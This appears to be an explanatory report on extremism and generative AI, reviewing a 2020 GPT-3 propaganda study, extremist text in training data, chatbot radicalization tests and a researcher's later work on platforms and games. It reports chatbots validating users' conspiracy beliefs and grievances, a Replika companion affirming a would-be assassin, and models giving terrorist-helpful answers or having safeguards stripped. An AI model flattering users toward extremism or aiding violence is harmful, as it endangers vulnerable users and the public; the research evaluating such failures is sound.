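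Extremists did adopt the technology, though it took them years, and they use it mostly to help produce content. McGuffie and Newhouse most feared a forum full of synthetic members that would make a tiny movement look large. Nobody seems to have documented such a forum, though a convincing one would be hard to notice.

### Copycat models

The forecast of large-scale recruitment depended on somebody releasing a model as capable as GPT-3 without safeguards. Downloadable models surpassed GPT-3 years ago, and their developers cannot control how users change them. In March 2024 Wells still thought a fully working "terrorist GPT" would need more computing power and skill than most groups had. This is much less plausible now that a group can adapt a strong model.

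The clearest example of an ideological chatbot is Arya, from the far-right social network Gab. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, tested it alongside nine mainstream systems with prompts about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026), in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, rated 162 of Arya's 180 responses as high-risk, compared with about one in 30 from the mainstream systems. All ten systems faced the same kinds of prompt, so the difference shows how much a chatbot's responses depend on its developer. But Gab is a company that runs its chatbot openly, and Arya is not an open-weight model. Its existence confirms that somebody would build a chatbot for such views, but not that a terrorist group would use a free model to recruit.

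The evidence on that narrower question is thin. Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, called terrorist chatbots "more a spectre than a reality". On Character.ai, where users create personas for others to talk to, he found bots based on fascist thinkers and terrorists, but could not tell whether extremists or jokers had made them. Criminals have gone further and built language models for fraud and hacking. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, also says that cybercriminals use AI in more sophisticated ways than extremists do, but warns that the line between the two groups is eroding.

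The 2020 paper contrasted OpenAI's strong safeguards with future copycat models that would lack them. This contrast has turned out to be too simple, because a person who wants help may not need a copycat. ICCT reports a test of 27 models by Tech Against Terrorism in which about a third gave answers that would help a terrorist.

### Extremist writing in the training data

McGuffie and Newhouse were impressed by how much GPT-3 knew about extremist communities without any fine-tuning. Nikolaev and Mattheis have since investigated where such knowledge might come from. They randomly sampled 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens that developers use to train language models. They asked several models whether each document was extremist under one of three definitions, then rechecked the positive answers with another model. With the most cautious classifier,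 150 to 176 documents remained, depending on the definition.

Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, then read 30 of these closely. She classified ten as extremist, nine of them right-wing, and two of those called openly for violence. Six more were hate speech without the usual extremist narratives. The others included news reports about terrorism and angry partisan writing.

If a third of the remaining documents are truly extremist, the rate is about one in 3,500. With only 30 texts, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. The researchers call their estimate a lower bound because they had no good way to count the extremist documents their classifiers missed. Dolma is so large that even a low rate matters, and they estimate that it contains hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content or hate speech.

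Dolma and GPT-3's training data are different datasets, but both draw heavily on Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. GPT-3's training data therefore probably included much similar writing, which would explain how three examples could make it write like a believer. The sample contained no jihadist propaganda, only one news story about jihadists. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest that platforms may remove banned organizations' material more thoroughly. This might be one reason short prompts produced such fluent far-right text in the GPT-3 study, while Baele's team found that it had to fine-tune.

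Developers could filter such documents out, but Nikolaev and Mattheis leave open whether they should. Removing them makes a model less likely to repeat them. The alternative is to keep them with proper context.

### Mass propaganda and private conversation

No published study appears to show that synthetic text has radicalized anyone. Such a study would have to follow people who had read the text, compare them with similar people who had not, and measure a change that usually takes months. Deliberately exposing vulnerable people to propaganda would also be unethical. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data even on how engagement with extremist topics in general relates to real-world action.

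Most of the alarming recent cases concern people using chatbots to help carry out violence, not radicalization by AI. ICCT counts at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) lists more than 30 public cases worldwide, linked to over 70 deaths, in which AI acted as an "operational assistant". ICCT deliberately looked for operational use, and the counts can't show how the attackers came to want violence.

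A school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 is closer to the subject of the 2020 paper. A 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls, and *AI at the Centre* (Baumgartner, 2025) reports that he emailed a manifesto to a newspaper just beforehand. According to the German broadcaster DW, he had written it with ChatGPT's help. CTEC had twice tested this kind of text. But he used the manifesto to announce an attack he was about to carry out, so it is not evidence that machine-written text had radicalized him.

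The best-documented case of a chatbot contributing to someone's radicalization predates ChatGPT. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow, nominally in revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919. He had spent weeks talking to "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika, and believed she was an angel he would meet again after death. Allen wrote in December 2025 that this was still the only confirmed case of a chatbot aiding someone's self-radicalization toward political violence, although a French court was dealing with a possible second. Chail also had mental health problems, and nobody can say what he would have done without Sarai.

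Dukić and colleagues call the case "paradigmatic", which is a strong claim to base on one man. They find it typical because the chatbot kept agreeing with him without ever explicitly advocating terrorism. They think this danger is more immediate than the deliberate production of propaganda, because many chatbots tend to agree with their users and nobody else is present to object.

Their tests give this some support. They simulated users moving through three phases, from first curiosity to hardening beliefs to talk of action, and scored about 1,800 responses for risk on a scale of one to five. Among the mainstream systems, the average score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. The responses did not become much more careful as the prompts moved closer to violence. Companion apps did worse than general-purpose chatbots, and the most common fault in high-risk answers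 was validating a conspiracy theory. Only one model, Claude, consistently calmed the conversation down. The half-point rise is modest, and because researchers wrote the prompts, the tests did not measure whether real users' views changed.

The Christchurch Call Foundation's test, called Elevate, has the same limitation but separates two situations. Mackenzie Rice of the foundation explained the design to Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* In some conversations a simulated user looks for information, and the chatbot should recognize when to decline. In others the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making it more ideological. A chatbot fails a conversation when most of the judges rate it a failure. Rice said the judges often disagreed about where harm begins. This is unsurprising, because many people complain to a chatbot without moving toward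 violence.

Newhouse's 2020 warning about chatbots came close to this problem, but he had in mind a chatbot built by extremists. The paper's criteria for radicalizing content also fit this problem poorly, because they concern whether a text builds a group identity and makes a movement look large, and a private conversation with a companion app need not do either. Several of the paper's remedies also fit poorly. Detectors and public education would help people who mistake synthetic text for human writing, but people who open a companion app already know they are talking to a program.

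## What has Newhouse studied and said since 2020 about extremism, moderation and AI?

After the GPT-3 paper, Newhouse went back to studying extremists more than the tools they might use. His CV lists him as CTEC's deputy director until May 2023 and then as its senior research fellow for emerging technology until August 2024. He was also a consultant from February to October 2022 to the US House committee that investigated the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. He has been working on his doctorate at Boulder since 2023. His *About* page, last updated in April 2026, also lists him as a non-resident senior fellow at the Middlebury Institute.

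The institute is closing. In August 2025 Middlebury's trustees voted to end its in-person degree programs because of low enrollment and persistent losses, The Middlebury Campus reported in *College to close MIIS by June 2027* (2025). According to Middlebury, Soka University of America has since signed an agreement to buy the Monterey campus and will continue some graduate programs there from the fall of 2027. CTEC still operates under Jason Blazakis, and its home page includes research from 2026. Middlebury's president, Ian Baucom, wrote in May 2026 that the college would keep its affiliation with CTEC through the summer of 2027. Neither university seems to have announced plans for the center after that.

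### The network argument

Newhouse made his main argument of these years in "The Threat is the Network", a June 2021 article about neo-fascist accelerationism, the belief that people should use violence to hasten the collapse of society. He argued that the Atomwaffen Division, one of the groups in the GPT-3 tests, was one node in a network of small groups that shared members, chat channels and a visual style. Much of that network had formed on the Iron March forum. Many researchers and reporters had instead treated Atomwaffen as a parent organization with offshoots around the world.

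Feuerkrieg Division, a group that emerged in the Baltic region in 2018, is a good example. Its founder, reportedly a 13-year-old Estonian boy, angrily refused an offer to merge with Atomwaffen, although journalists called the group Atomwaffen's Baltic cell. He also forbade members to join other groups, but they did so anyway. When Feuerkrieg announced in February 2020 that it was disbanding after a wave of arrests, members moved on to similar groups. That July, former Atomwaffen members launched a successor group under a new name.

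If most members of a group also belong to two or three others, closing it takes away their name and chat room but not their contacts. Newhouse's policy conclusion, given on his *Research* page, is that enforcement against individuals and groups is "necessary but not sufficient".

Other researchers took up the argument. Upchurch (2021), in *The Iron March Forum and the Evolution of the Skull Mask Neo-Fascist Network*, added an account of how the network turned from activism to terrorism, partly through violent initiation rituals that got members used to violence. The argument also fits a forum that appeared in 2025, eight years after Iron March went offline, and presents itself as Iron March's heir. The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism describes it in *New Neo-Nazi Web Forum “Fash Front” Reinvigorating Violent Accelerationist Movement*.

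The evidence that the groups overlapped is strong, since it comes largely from leaked chats and criminal cases. The evidence that enforcement falls short is weaker, because Newhouse concentrated on three of the most prominent and violent groups and did not estimate how much violence the arrests had prevented. By his own account, the authorities stopped several planned attacks, and an FBI operation in early 2020 nearly destroyed the first version of one group, The Base. The network could therefore have survived but become much less dangerous. The new forum could also have copied Iron March's look without inheriting its members.

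### Parler, January 6 and the platforms

Platforms face a similar problem, because banned users can regroup elsewhere. In *Right-wing users flock to Parler as social media giants rein in misinformation*, Newhouse (2020) described how Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, doubled to ten million members in a month as larger platforms tightened their rules. Parler had only two rules, one against spam or bots and one against knowingly allowing crime. White supremacists, QAnon believers and mainstream conservatives therefore met in the same comment threads. Newhouse warned that because the site tolerated violent movements, one or more members might commit violence.

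The attack on the Capitol happened about six weeks later, and Amazon stopped hosting Parler. Newhouse published an updated version of his article in The Conversation as *Big Tech’s rejection of Parler shuts down a site favored by Trump supporters*. He noted that Gab, which had lost its service providers after a mass shooting in 2018, was back online and had reportedly gained hundreds of thousands of users since Parler's shutdown.

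He also reviewed posts from between mid-December and January 5. In *Far-right activists on social media telegraphed violence*, published in The Conversation, he reported thousands of posts that treated the coming protest as a revolution, and hundreds of Parler users who expected or wanted a physical battle or civil war. Explicit talk of storming the Capitol was infrequent, and he acknowledged that nobody may have planned the storming. His website calls the article a "January 6th prediction", but he published it after the attack. The Parler article appeared before the attack, but it named no date or target. Newhouse did not compare the posts with those made before protests that stayed peaceful, which would be necessary to know how useful such posts are as a warning.

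Newhouse gained access to much better evidence on the House committee's team examining extremism and social media. The committee subpoenaed Alphabet, Meta, Reddit and Twitter. He and two colleagues, Dean Jackson and Meghan Conroy, described the team's findings in Just Security's *Insiders’ View of the January 6th Committee’s Social Media Investigation* (2023). For the 2020 election, they found little direct evidence that large platforms went easy on violent and misleading content to protect their profits, though they had expected to find it. Employees who wanted stronger action more often met resistance for political reasons. At Twitter, for example, a senior manager blocked a draft policy on coded calls for violence, saying that some of the phrases could refer to self-defense. Staff concluded that the manager really wanted to avoid a controversial crackdown on right-wing users.

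Between the 2020 election and January 6, nearly all of Facebook's fastest-growing groups belonged to the "Stop the Steal" movement. The investigators found that this growth came from a small number of organizers who sent huge numbers of invitations, not from the recommendation algorithm. Many of these organizers used backup groups to replace the ones Facebook removed, so deleting groups one at a time could not work well. Facebook already had a policy against loose networks that cause coordinated harm, and the head of its dangerous organizations team told the committee that the company could have used it.

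Jackson, Conroy and Newhouse concluded that lawmakers concentrate too much on algorithms. They argued that even without recommendations, platforms would be searchable libraries of extremist material. A draft memo by committee staff, available through Just Security (2023), likewise ranked "shoddy content moderation" and inconsistent policies above recommendation algorithms as contributors to the attack. The argument is convincing for the Facebook groups but hard to extend to YouTube, because outsiders lack the data to check YouTube's claims about its algorithm. The three investigators acknowledged this, and their first recommendation was therefore to give researchers more data. Little of this reached the committee's final report, which named Donald Trump as the central cause. Lawfare contrasts that account with the investigators' "richer and more complicated" picture.

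Newhouse had sounded more worried about algorithms in a 2022 interview with Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper. He hoped that European rules on advertising and privacy would spread to the United States and help break up "algorithmic, systemic radicalization pipelines". The two positions differ in emphasis but are compatible, since an algorithm could draw some people toward extremism over the years without accounting for how one protest movement grew.

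In the same interview he said it was a "fairly open" question whether deplatforming, or banning users, works, though he was sure that it hurts influencers, who need a large audience. He thought companies limited their own options by following the First Amendment, which restricts the government and not them. He also said that the people who produce extremist content are often the least violent members of a network, and that this division of labor helps the movement withstand police pressure.

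Newhouse's broadest claim was that loneliness and alienation are the best single predictor of radicalization, and he used it to argue for spending on programs that improve people's social relationships. Even if the claim is right, it would be of little use for identifying dangerous individuals, because most lonely people never become extremists.

### Extremism in games

Newhouse told Seven Days that his interest in online extremism began during an internship at a video game magazine, when he saw the "Gamergate" harassment campaigns target female colleagues. Since 2022 he has published several studies of games with the researcher Rachel Kowert.

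In *Breaking the Building Blocks of Hate* (2022), Kowert, Botelho and Newhouse studied three privately run servers for Minecraft, a building game popular with children and teenagers. They analyzed about 1.46 million chat messages from 9,008 users over three months, using keyword searches and Perspective, a program that scores text for toxicity. They classed 2 percent of the messages as severely toxic and 0.5 percent as hateful. Moderators took 458 disciplinary actions in that time. Temporary bans appeared to work best, and players who received one sent 93 percent fewer hateful messages afterward.

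That figure is uncertain because the researchers could match only 48 incidents to the chat logs and had no comparison group of offenders whom moderators had left alone. Moderators tend to step in when a player is behaving at his worst, and some players would have calmed down anyway. The server with the fullest rules and the most moderators per player had the least abuse, but its players were also older and mostly cooperated instead of fighting each other. Three servers are too few to separate these explanations. The team found no link between how often moderators acted and how toxic a server was over time.

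For the next study, *Taking it to the extreme* (2024), Kowert, Kilmer and Newhouse collected 423 completed survey questionnaires in early 2023. They analyzed 361, after removing people who lived outside the United States and Britain and a few unreliable responses. About 77 percent had witnessed misogyny in or around games, and the same share had witnessed racism. Sixty-two percent had witnessed white nationalism, and 31 percent said they had been a direct target of it. Newhouse helped design the study and obtain funding, and his coauthors did the analysis.

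The survey probably overstates how common extremism is. Its participants were volunteers willing to talk about bad behavior in games, and they may well have seen more of it than most players. In 2019 the Anti-Defamation League found that a much smaller share of online players, 23 percent, encountered discussions of white supremacist ideology, although the two surveys asked different questions. The definitions were also broad. The paper describes extremism as the belief that one group's survival requires hostile action against another, but the survey counted any prejudice against women as misogyny, so a sexist insult made in anger over a lost game would count.

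In *Extremist identity creation through performative infighting on Steam*, Newhouse and Kowert (2025) mapped who belonged to which group instead of using self-reports. Steam is the largest store for PC games and has user groups much like Facebook's. Newhouse and Kowert started with one eco-fascist group of 173 members, collected every other group those members had joined, and then collected all the members of those groups. This method, called snowball sampling, produced 11,591 groups and about 3.4 million users, most of whom are probably ordinary players.

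To find the extremists among them, the researchers counted shared members. If M(u, g) is 1 when user u belongs to group g and 0 otherwise, the strength of the tie between groups g and h is

w(g, h) = Σ M(u, g) · M(u, h), summed over all users u

The ten groups most strongly tied to the first each shared between 28 and 60 members with it, and all ten openly displayed far-right symbols or language. This is a good sign for the method, because a popular ordinary group could easily have shared many members with it too.

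Nearby, the researchers found at least 40 groups fighting mock "wars", with published lists of allies and enemies. They call this "performative infighting", a show of hostility among people on the same side. They argue that it advertises the groups, marks who belongs, and helps the network survive bans, since anyone whose group disappears can use the lists to find the others. One central group had come back at least eight times. This is some of the best evidence for Newhouse's 2021 argument, although the number of relaunches does not show how many members returned each time. It is also hard to tell whether the participants planned this resilience or it was a by-product of a joke.

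None of the three studies can show that games recruit extremists. A study of recruitment would have to observe players before their first contact with extremists and compare them with similar players who had no such contact. The Steam data cover people already in the groups, and the survey recorded what players saw and how they responded, but not whether it changed their beliefs. Kowert and colleagues say their survey does not suggest that gaming causes radicalization. Greipl and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking down the Candy Crush Terrorist*, note that researchers often discuss recruitment through games but know little about its extent. Their own study found no strong evidence that gaming is a straightforward driver of extremism, according to the editorial *The dark and the light side of gaming, volume II* (2026).

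In *Measuring Online-Offline Relationships in Political Violence*, Newhouse describes his dissertation on when online extremist communities produce violence offline. He plans to test whether the structure of a network, or growing agreement in its members' language, predicts later attacks, and to use changes in platforms' policies as natural experiments. He aims to defend the dissertation in May 2027.

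Some of his work on games was for companies. At CTEC he managed student researchers on a project with the gaming platform Roblox to detect and limit networks of violent and hateful users. Another project, with Spectrum Labs, built datasets of online toxicity, white supremacy and violent behavior in seven languages. His CV lists no results for either project.

### Generative AI since 2020

Newhouse's last post at CTEC, which he held from June 2023, included leading research on how AI and other new technologies affect extremism. Chatbots were spreading quickly at the time, but his CV lists no publication on extremists' use of generative AI after the GPT-3 paper, and his *Writing* page has no article on AI. On his *Speaking & Press* page, he offers talks on AI safety and the misuse of language models, but none of the past talks listed there is on those subjects. The page names media outlets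 that have covered his work but doesn't include what he told them. These sources are not enough to tell whether he still expects what he and McGuffie forecast in 2020, or what he thinks of today's chatbots.

His use of language models as research tools is easier to document. At the National Humanities Alliance, where he has been a research fellow since October 2025, he combines several models that run on local computers with older text-analysis methods to study careers described on LinkedIn. He has also built a classifier for extremist content from DistilBERT, a small language model that researchers commonly adapt to sort texts. He reports an F1 score of 94 percent, a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are extremist) with recall (the share of extremist texts that the program flags):

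F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score depends heavily on the test material. A program that does well on an even mix of extremist and harmless texts could still produce mostly false alarms when run on a whole platform, as the detector CTEC tried in 2019 did.

Since October 2025 Newhouse has also held a $3,000 fellowship from the Institute for Humane Studies to study polarization and political behavior in language models. The project concerns the models' own behavior, unlike his 2019 and 2020 tests of what extremists could make a model write. He still listed it as current work in April 2026, with no publication from it.
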